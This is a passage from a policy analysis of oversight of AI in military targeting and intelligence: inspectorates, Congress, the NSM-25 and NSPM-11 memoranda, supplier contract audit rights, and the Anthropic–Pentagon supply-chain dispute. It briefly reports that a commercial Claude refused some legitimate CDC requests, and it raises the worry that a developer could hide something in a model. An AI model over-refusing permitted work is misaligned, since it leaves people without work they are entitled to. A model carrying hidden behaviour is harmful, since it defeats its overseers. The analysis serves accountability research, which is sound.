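AI can make shared intelligence look stronger than it is. Suppose an agency's model flags a man as a possible courier and the agency sends his name to a partner in another country. The partner adds him to a watchlist and later reports to the first agency that he is "of security interest". An analyst there may mistake this for independent confirmation, although both reports come from the same model's output. Each inspectorate can examine only its own country's agency, so both can miss the circular reporting unless the agencies record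 where each claim came from.

At their 2025 meeting, the oversight bodies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) discussed information sharing with other countries and compared their approaches to AI. The summary by FIORC, their joint council, records an invitation to explore more collaborative oversight. Joint inspections would be more useful, but each state would have to let foreign inspectors see its secrets, or at least let its own inspectors discuss them with foreign counterparts.

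There is a similar gap in oversight when an agency gives its output to the armed forces. IPCO inspects the Ministry of Defence's use of surveillance powers, and the CTIVD oversees the Dutch military intelligence service, but neither reviews air strikes. Defence watchdogs, military investigators and parliaments do that. If an agency reports a "possible courier" and a targeting cell drops the word "possible", the intelligence inspectorate may find the original report in order and never learn that a missile killed the man. A military investigator may see the edited target file but not the score behind it.

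In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published a US intelligence bill. One section covers clearly labelling AI outputs in targeting workflows, and another covers a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. A label would let the targeting cell, and any later investigator, see that a model had contributed to the file, though it would not make the output more accurate.

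Britain already has one form of oversight that covers intelligence after it leaves the agency. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks whether officials comply with published principles on questioning detainees held overseas and on passing or receiving intelligence about them. In 2024 it found four cases, all minor, in which officials had misapplied the principles. The principles do not cover intelligence that helps someone choose a target for a strike. To extend them to such intelligence, the government would have to require the armed forces to tell IPCO when they had acted on an agency's report and what had happened to the person it named.

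## Defence watchdogs and parliaments

Inspectors general, national audit offices and parliamentary defence committees are the main bodies that can examine how the armed forces use an intelligence agency's report to choose a target. They can demand documents about a targeting tool and question the people who run it, and some parliaments can refuse to fund it, but none of these bodies approves strikes.

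### What each body can demand

The Pentagon's inspector general is part of the department but reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has found gaps in the Pentagon's testing and AI offices. The table compares them with the US armed services committees, one British body and one Israeli body.

| Body | Who chooses and can remove its head | What it can demand | What it can impose |
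|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | The president, with Senate approval for the appointment only | Department records and staff; documents from companies | Nothing; it recommends |
| GAO | The president appoints, with Senate approval; Congress removes | Agency records, if necessary by suing, though not for some intelligence activities | Nothing; it recommends |
| US armed services committees | The parties in each chamber | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if a majority agrees | Reporting duties and limits on spending, if Congress passes them |
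| UK Defence Committee | Members of Parliament elect the chair | People and papers, though ministers can in practice refuse | Nothing; the government replies to its reports |
| Israel's State Comptroller | Parliament, for a single seven-year term | Documents and explanations from the army | Nothing; parliament can keep parts of its reports secret |

The defence secretary may forbid the inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation that would require sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if that is necessary to protect national security, and must then give Congress the reasons. This exception could matter a great deal for targeting software, because nearly everything in a wartime target file is either operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general's office can also choose a narrow subject. Its 2022 evaluation of Project Maven examined how officials managed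 the contracts, not how often the models were wrong.

Committees can hear witnesses in secret, so an official can tell them a tool's error rate even if that figure would help an enemy who learned it. A House Armed Services Committee hearing on intelligence and AI covered targeting processes and legal vetting, according to Govly's summary, and a classified session was due to follow. Members cannot repeat in public what they learn in such a session. To act on it, they have to persuade colleagues who may not have been at the session.

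Parliaments' strongest power is over money. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the committees unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. This put pressure on the person who could release the video and took no money from the troops. Legislators could use the same method to get Maven's error rates. A threat to cut Maven's funding would be less credible, because few legislators would want to disable a targeting system during a war.

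Britain's Defence Committee cannot attach conditions to the defence budget, and like any committee, it can only ask about what it knows exists. In 2022 a defence official accidentally leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept the leak secret from the public and nearly all of Parliament from September 2023 to July 2025. A ministry could keep a fault in a classified targeting tool secret without a court order.

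Israel's State Comptroller is harder for the executive to remove than an American inspector general, but a war can delay the comptroller's work. In June 2024, Israel's High Court temporarily suspended the comptroller's inquiry into the failures of the army and the domestic security service around the Hamas attack of October 2023.

### The 2025 dismissals

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice of each removal, with detailed, case-specific reasons. This gives Congress time to object but no way to keep an inspector in office. Trump gave no notice, and the emails to the inspectors cited only changing priorities. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found the dismissals unlawful. She declined to reinstate the eight because the president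 could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

The Pentagon office kept working, and in December 2025, under an acting head, it reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined an interview but gave a written statement. The report is good evidence that career investigators were still willing to criticise the secretary. But a journalist had already published the messages in that case. Investigators looking into a targeting tool would probably start with much less, and would depend on the department for nearly all their evidence.

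No public evidence links the dismissals to AI, but like those of the top military lawyers, they may make successors more cautious.

### Hearings on AI and targeting

Early in the war with Iran, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI in it, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The chair, Mike Rogers, told the outlet, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that." The committee does have a large workload, overseeing a budget of more than a trillion dollars, but his remark also shows that its legal powers achieve little when the chair does not want to use them. Members of the minority party can ask questions at hearings, but they usually cannot issue a subpoena without votes from the majority.

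Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth at an Armed Services hearing that spring that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The question matters, but an official can truthfully answer that a human always decides without telling legislators how well the tool works.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Questions that call for numbers would be especially hard to evade. A committee could ask how many of last month's strikes began with a recommendation from Maven, and what share of its recommendations operators rejected. It could also ask who last changed the confidence threshold and how the error rate changed afterwards. If the department cannot answer, the committee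 will still have learned that nobody is keeping these records.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Unlike the defence committees, the commission, a bipartisan body of House members, cannot send bills to the House floor or help set the Pentagon's budget.

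The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes well beyond better oversight and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The hearing put informed criticism on the public record, along with documents including Abraham's investigation of Lavender. But none of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon, so nobody could confirm or correct the critics' account of what American operators do.

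### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

The executive branch has also written rules for itself. In October 2024, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) ordered a framework to sort national-security uses of AI by risk.

The framework, published the same day, barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and assigned trained people to supervise it. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers. The first rule addressed the risk that a lawyer would rely on the tool's own casualty estimate. The second addressed the risk that a report would name a suspect without saying how likely the AI was to have flagged that person wrongly.

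A second category, "high-impact" uses, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, rights or national security, among other things. The minimum practices for these uses required agencies to weigh benefits against risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, reduce unlawful bias, train and assess users, provide human oversight and keep monitoring the results. The phrase "principal basis" was open to interpretation. An agency could say that a tool was never a principal basis for a strike because an officer had also looked at a drone feed, even if that officer almost always agreed with the tool.

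The rules relied mostly on internal review. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year, but the list went to the agency's head and the president's national security adviser. Agencies could waive the minimum practices under procedures they ran themselves. Because the rules rested on a presidential memorandum, the next president could cancel them.

Trump did so on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The table compares the two.

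| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Faster adoption, with risk management | Faster adoption, with assurance and accountability |
| Forbidden uses | A framework listed them | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Riskier uses | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | No separate category |
| Responsible officials | A human chain of command, chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
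| Reporting | Yearly inventory to the agency head and national security adviser | Left to a later governance policy |
| Whistleblowers | Agencies must ensure sufficient protection | No provision |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, sees more continuity than change. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen, says that experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to answer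 for military AI.

The memorandum still requires rigorous testing of all AI systems in national security, and it required the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods for White House review by 3 October 2026. But it gives no role to inspectors general or Congress. Commanders answer to their superiors, who answer to the defence secretary and finally to the president, and all of them want the same operations to succeed.

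The governance policy could fill some of these gaps. The memorandum gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September 2026. No such policy appears to have become public by 9 December, but officials may have issued it without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. The policy must include reporting requirements, but the memorandum does not specify what agencies must report, how often, or to whom, so these details are unknown.

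It does call for as much consistency as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require minimum practices for high-impact AI, so something like Biden's category could return. They also require a yearly inventory of AI uses, but exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If the new policy copied that exemption, Congress would gain very little.

### The defence bill for 2027

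Legislators can make rules that last longer than a presidential memorandum. Congress sets policy and authorises spending for the Pentagon each year through the National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told both armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

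That month the Senate committee put a set of AI rules into its draft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely followed a Democratic bill, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. They also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, whose aim, as reported by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, was to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft urged the Pentagon to use more AI while requiring it to:

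- let human operators supervise, interrupt and shut down the systems;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository;
- follow a version of the weapons directive's review process written into law;
- keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The record-keeping duty would have been especially valuable to outside reviewers, since no public rule now specifically requires the military to log what a targeting tool recommended. The repository would have let analysts study mistakes that operators caught in time as well as those that killed someone. Whether either duty would have applied to Maven depends on how the law defined the systems it covered, because much of the draft was about autonomous weapons. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July has a similar limit. According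 to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. A tool might already comply if a person approves its recommendations, even if each approval takes only twenty seconds.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which both chambers must still approve. Title II, which covers research and testing, includes several provisions on testing. Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers deputy directors of the Pentagon's operational test office and the availability of the office's annual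 reports. The section's heading suggests that legislators noticed the office had removed the links to 25 years of reports. Other sections cover a repository for test data, an alternative testing route for certain programmes, and a pilot scheme to protect the data in AI systems.

None of the section headings in Title II mentions human judgment, records of target selection or a repository for AI incidents, though negotiators may have moved those rules to another title rather than dropped them. The bill also contains the Intelligence Authorization Act, where the Senate Intelligence Committee's proposal to label AI outputs in targeting would naturally fit. In its one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee promises faster development of autonomous systems and does not mention oversight of AI. The bill also sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's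 *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

### The case against outside oversight

Many officers would say that these bodies already have enough power, or too much. A commander can lose a career or face a court martial for ordering a bad strike, but an inspector faces no penalty for delaying a good one. Existing law depends on who is responsible for a decision, as ABC 17 News reports, and the software does not change that as long as a person makes the decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. An outside reviewer could even weaken responsibility by spreading it across more people.

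Review also takes time. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is greatly increasing the speed at which commanders must observe, decide and act. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which supports safeguards, acknowledges that AI can process information faster than any human team and that this affects tactical outcomes.

Rivals may not accept comparable limits. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, describes how Russia's armed forces use freely available American, Chinese and European models without paying to develop their own. An army that waits for an auditor while under fire may lose people because of the delay.

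These arguments are strong against requiring outside approval before a strike, but hardly anyone proposes that. If an independent panel spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran, the reviews would take about 57 hours a day, more than two panels could do working around the clock. Every strike would also wait at least ten minutes, long enough for a mobile launcher to drive away. An audit carried out a month later would not delay the strike. It requires the software to record what happened, which it can do without holding anyone up, and the force to give the auditor access.

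A commander's accountability also depends on later review, because a commander can answer only for mistakes that someone discovers. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon cannot determine whether its forces used AI in the 2024 strikes in Iraq. Without that information, nobody in the chain of command can answer for the tool's performance. A superior who judges each strike separately may also miss a fault that causes one mistake in each of twenty units. If the fault is a threshold that the superior set, they would have to investigate their own decision. Horowitz supports accountability through the chain of command, but says it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, and he urges Congress to continue its oversight.

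Finding errors can make a force more effective against its rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that operations in 2026 exposed how low American munitions stocks are. If one in ten of 13,000 strikes (an invented rate) hit the wrong object and each used one missile, the force would have wasted 1,300 missiles. An audit that helped to halve the error rate would have saved 650 of them, as well as the lives of some of the people in buildings struck by mistake.

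The objection still holds in several cases. A missile-defence crew with ten seconds to act cannot consult anyone, and even its own approval may be a formality. Suspending a faulty tool can do harm if troops have no substitute, so the force and the overseer would need to agree in peacetime when to suspend it and what to use instead. Inspections during a battle can take up a small staff's time, which is a reason to collect logs automatically and postpone interviews. Each additional person who reads a target file also increases the risk of a leak.

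Deadlines in intelligence work are often longer. British agencies manage even though a judge must approve their most intrusive warrants in advance, with an exception that lets them act first in an emergency. If a tool will add thousands of people to a watchlist next month, waiting a week for outside approval may do very little harm.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national-security lawyer, explains in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* why legislators find these tools so hard to oversee. Secrecy already makes national-security agencies a black box to the public, hiding what they do and why. When these agencies adopt AI that their own staff cannot fully explain, they put a second black box inside the first.

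Overseers need both access to secret information and the technical ability to explain a model's output. Suppose a cleared committee member asks why a tool flagged a man who turned out to be a schoolteacher. The officials are willing to answer, but they know only that the model gave him a score of 87. A university researcher might be able to find out why, but has no clearance to see the model or the man's file. Courts face the same difficulty, and a case may never reach them.

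Deeks worries about how opaque AI models affect the standards a democracy applies to its officials, who should obey the law, act competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for the results. Secrecy already makes it harder for outsiders to enforce these standards, and officials have usually partly compensated by questioning one another. An opaque model makes that questioning less useful too, because a lawyer who asks for reasons may get only a number.

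One of her main remedies is a law for high-risk national-security AI that borrows from the American rules on covert action. Under those rules, the president must approve each covert operation in a written finding and notify the intelligence committees, normally before it begins. The AI law would require senior officials to approve the riskiest uses and tell Congress about them. Legislators would then have a list of these uses, which the leaders of the House committee lacked during the war with Iran. The law would also record which senior official approved the adoption of each tool, without slowing individual strikes.

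The comparison with covert operations has limits. A president can consider covert operations one at a time because there are few of them, whereas the Pentagon has hundreds of uses of AI. The law would need a narrow definition of high risk, and agencies would have an incentive to describe their tools as falling just outside it. Congress would also need notice of important changes as well as of the first use, because an update can quickly change a model's behaviour, while a covert operation has a fairly definite purpose.

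Notification also would not show legislators how the model works. To oversee the tool, they need people who can read test results, and they need evidence that does not depend on explaining the model. An audit can establish that a tool is wrong about one village nomination in five even if nobody knows why. If GAO or an inspector general carried out the audit with full access, a committee could act on the result without understanding the code.

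Deeks does not expect Congress, the courts and the executive's own lawyers to provide enough oversight on their own, so she also looks to less traditional checks, including allies that share intelligence with the United States and the technology companies that supply its models. An ally can ask how a tool identified a person before acting on the result, and a company may know more about a model's weaknesses than the agency that bought it.

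## Suppliers as a barrier and as a check

Deeks sees technology companies as a possible check on national-security AI, but they can also obstruct other checks. A supplier may hold the model, the training data, its own test results and, if the software runs on its computers, part of the logs.

### Who holds the evidence

Sometimes neither the company nor the customer has the whole record. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the language model Claude and has supplied national-security versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring feature gives them. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before staff may use it, and Anthropic does not supervise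 the tests. Someone investigating a false intelligence report might therefore need evidence from Anthropic about how it trained the model and from the Pentagon about what its staff asked.

Companies often protect their part of a tool as a trade secret, and they have good reason to, because a competitor who obtained a model's weights could copy years of work. But trade secrecy is a better reason to limit publication than to refuse inspection. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, so a company can show its test results to a government auditor with some confidence that they will stay private. The public may then see only an edited report.

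The buyer's own rights can be unclear too. Officials on the Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that they had struggled to work out which data and intellectual-property rights they needed before awarding contracts. They still wanted more training after a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff. The US disaster agency, FEMA, could not share the output of a damage-assessment tool with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. A defence ministry with a similar contract might need the supplier's consent before giving past outputs to an outside auditor.

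The type of contract also matters. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a type that is mostly exempt from the normal federal purchasing rules. The exemption attracts companies that dislike those rules, but GAO has found that it risks reducing accountability and transparency.

### Contract terms that would give a watchdog access

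A defence ministry can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on overseers' access before it signs a contract with the supplier. The table shows how four useful contract terms would apply to the hypothetical launcher-finding tool.

| Term | What the supplier would have to do | What a watchdog could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Open the model, training records and test results to a named outside body, and make subcontractors do the same | The training data include almost no villages with tin roofs |
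| Log export | Deliver complete logs in a readable format, including after the contract ends | How often the tool was wrong, from a random sample that the supplier did not choose |
| Notice of model changes | Announce each new version 30 days ahead and keep the old one available | Version 4.2 is about to replace the version that the lawyers reviewed |
| Incident reports | Report serious faults within days, including those that other customers find | A border agency has found that the tool mistakes water tankers for launchers |

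The contract should let the watchdog use these rights directly. If only the ministry can request an audit, a programme manager who expects bad results can decide not to ask for one.

US purchasing rules contain parts of this package. A standard clause lets GAO examine a contractor's records that directly relate to a contract, although it is mainly used to check costs. Defence contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this rule does not cover model errors such as mistaking tankers for launchers. Government-wide guidance from April 2025 directs agencies to include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one supplier, but it does not apply to national-security systems. It is unclear whether any defence contract combines all four terms in the table, since the public can read few of these contracts in full.

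An office that negotiates good terms may also have no routine way to share them with other offices. GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. All four agencies agreed to start collecting them.

In late 2026 it became harder for Congress to get information from suppliers. On 20 November, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), published with summaries of later developments, notes that contractors must also withhold any communications that officials determine are protected by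 executive privilege. The order covers subcontractors too. A company's own test results may fall outside the privilege, but the Pentagon will probably know about a committee's request for them before the committee gets an answer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also act as a check by limiting what customers may do with its product. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed staff to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, among other things. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

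In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

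Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal notice of the designation arrived the same day.

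Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a risk, such as sabotage, to its systems.

On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled on the first designation and the wider ban, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the supply-chain law. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the Pentagon's rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

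The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached a different result on the second designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. At the hearing in May, one of the two, Neomi Rao, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

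Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second law, whatever happens to the first designation.

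The worry about future versions has some basis, because testers who can only query a model cannot rule out that its developer has hidden something in it. But this applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. A right to inspect the model and its training records would reduce the risk for all suppliers, while excluding one company leaves the Pentagon just as dependent on its competitors' assurances.

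The dispute may also discourage other companies from objecting. One reason Michael gave for the designation was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. In a later declaration, he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to another software supplier. The record does not show whether the comment concerned Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Other suppliers may now decide not to ask whether their models are suitable for a task. CCIA, a computer-industry trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

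### What NSPM-11 demands of companies

While both cases were pending, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, set terms for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves it unclear whether a company could also disable a system if the government approved. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reads it as allowing this.

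The White House memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes companies working as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The memorandum does not explicitly forbid limits on use, but Crowell & Moring interpret it as ordering agencies to drop companies that want them. A narrower interpretation is possible, because a contract clause does not give a company the technical means to switch anything off. But a company that threatened to withdraw its licence after a breach could be accused of preventing use, and few suppliers would want to take that risk.

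There are good reasons for the rule against switching systems off. If a supplier disabled a missile-defence tool during an attack over a policy disagreement, soldiers could die. The rule on modifications could even help overseers, because a government that must approve every material change will probably record each one, and an inspector general could then ask for the list. But the memorandum does not require agencies to send the list to anyone outside the executive branch.

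### Whether limits on use are independent oversight

The main objection to letting suppliers set limits is that they are not accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier's continued control over lawful military uses of a critical AI system creates operational uncertainty. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, but the concern is reasonable, because a commander under attack should not have to wait for a company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

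Suppliers can also be wrong about what is harmful. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal in a targeting cell could delay staff who have no time to spare.

A supplier can also act as a check, because it may have seen a model fail in thousands of tests that the customer never ran. Its warning that a model is not reliable enough to choose targets is useful technical advice even if it has no right to make the final decision. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Companies are also free to decline work. But their knowledge is limited. Anthropic may know how often Claude misreads documents in general,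 but not how often it misreads reports from one Pentagon office. Its commercial interests may also make it slow to publicise serious faults.

The greatest weakness is that Anthropic cannot tell whether a customer is respecting its terms. The California court called the limits "purely contractual" because the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab.

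The two limits also don't cover most of what AI decision-support systems do. If an officer spends 20 seconds on a recommendation from Claude before approving each strike, this is probably not lethal autonomous warfare. An agency that uses Claude to sort the messages of a million foreigners is not conducting mass surveillance of Americans. A customer that dislikes even these narrow limits can use another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

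Limits on use therefore fail most of the five-question test of independence:

1. The Pentagon cannot appoint or dismiss Anthropic's executives, but it can stop buying from the company and exclude it from other contractors' work on its systems.
2. The Pentagon pays the supplier, directly or through another contractor, so the supplier may lose money by objecting.
3. The supplier has no right to see how the Pentagon uses the model.
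4. It can publish its own tests and opinions, as Anthropic did, but not classified facts about a particular use.
5. It can refuse to sell the next model, but cannot stop the Pentagon from using one that is already installed.

The limits are better understood as conditions of sale. They could contribute more to oversight if someone else could check compliance. Under the contract, a company that suspected a breach could report it to an inspector general with access to the prompts and logs. The inspector general could then tell the company whether the Pentagon had broken the terms, without revealing the operation, and report the details to the intelligence or defence committees in a classified session.

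## Investigating harm and deciding who is responsible

When a missile kills people who were not lawful targets, international law places the main duty to investigate on the state that fired it. The state must establish what happened, decide whether anyone broke the law and, in some cases, compensate the victims. If AI software recommended the target, investigators also have to work out what the software contributed.

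### When a state must investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest war crimes, which they cannot do without investigating. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, the duty extends to every war crime that a state's own forces may have committed.

An attack can kill civilians without breaking the law, so a civilian death does not always call for a criminal inquiry. The Minnesota Protocol, the UN's standards for investigating suspicious deaths, therefore sets two thresholds. When an attack appears to have caused casualties, the force should assess the facts, including how accurate the targeting was. When there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must investigate fully and prosecute those responsible.

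The European Court of Human Rights has developed more detailed standards. Investigators must be independent of the people involved, begin promptly, and be able to establish whether the use of force was justified and who was responsible. The victims' families must have some access to the process, and the public must see enough of it to judge it. The court applied these standards in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed villagers gathered around the tankers, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. The court held that Germany had to investigate even though the deaths occurred in Afghanistan, and that its investigation met these standards.

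The United States does not belong to that court's system, and it denies that its main human-rights treaty applies to its forces abroad. But it has joined the Geneva Conventions, so it must still investigate suspected war crimes.

AI makes these standards harder to meet. An officer from outside the chain of command may still lack independence if they approved the tool or chose its confidence threshold, or if only the supplier's engineers can explain its output to them. Delay also does more damage, because an update may replace the model, or a routine deletion may remove the log, before the investigation begins.

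### From allegation to finding

Armed forces name and divide the steps differently, but an investigation usually has to do the following.

| Step | After any strike | What an AI tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Match the allegation to a strike | Compare the time and place with strike records | Did software nominate the target? |
| Preserve evidence | Save video, messages and weapon fragments | Save the log, settings, source data and model version |
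| Assess whether civilians were harmed | Compare imagery with witnesses, hospital records and a site visit | Do not count the tool's own label as evidence |
| Decide whether to suspect a breach | Ask what people knew and which precautions they took | What did the operator see, and what did the screen leave out? |
| Find the cause | Interview those involved and reconstruct their decisions | Was the fault in the data, the model, a setting or a person's judgment? |
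| Report and follow up | Refer suspects, inform families, change procedures | Could the same fault have affected other strikes? |

In the hypothetical strike on a water tanker, the launcher-finding tool had mistaken the tanker for a missile launcher. An officer who read only the file on that strike would see what looks like an honest mistake, and might reasonably decide against a full investigation. The file alone wouldn't show whether the tool had made the same mistake before. If it had done so 11 times and the unit had a report about it, the strike would suggest that commanders had failed to take feasible precautions.

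After a mistaken strike, investigators should look for others with the same cause, because software can repeat a wrong database entry every time someone asks for targets.

### The school in Minab

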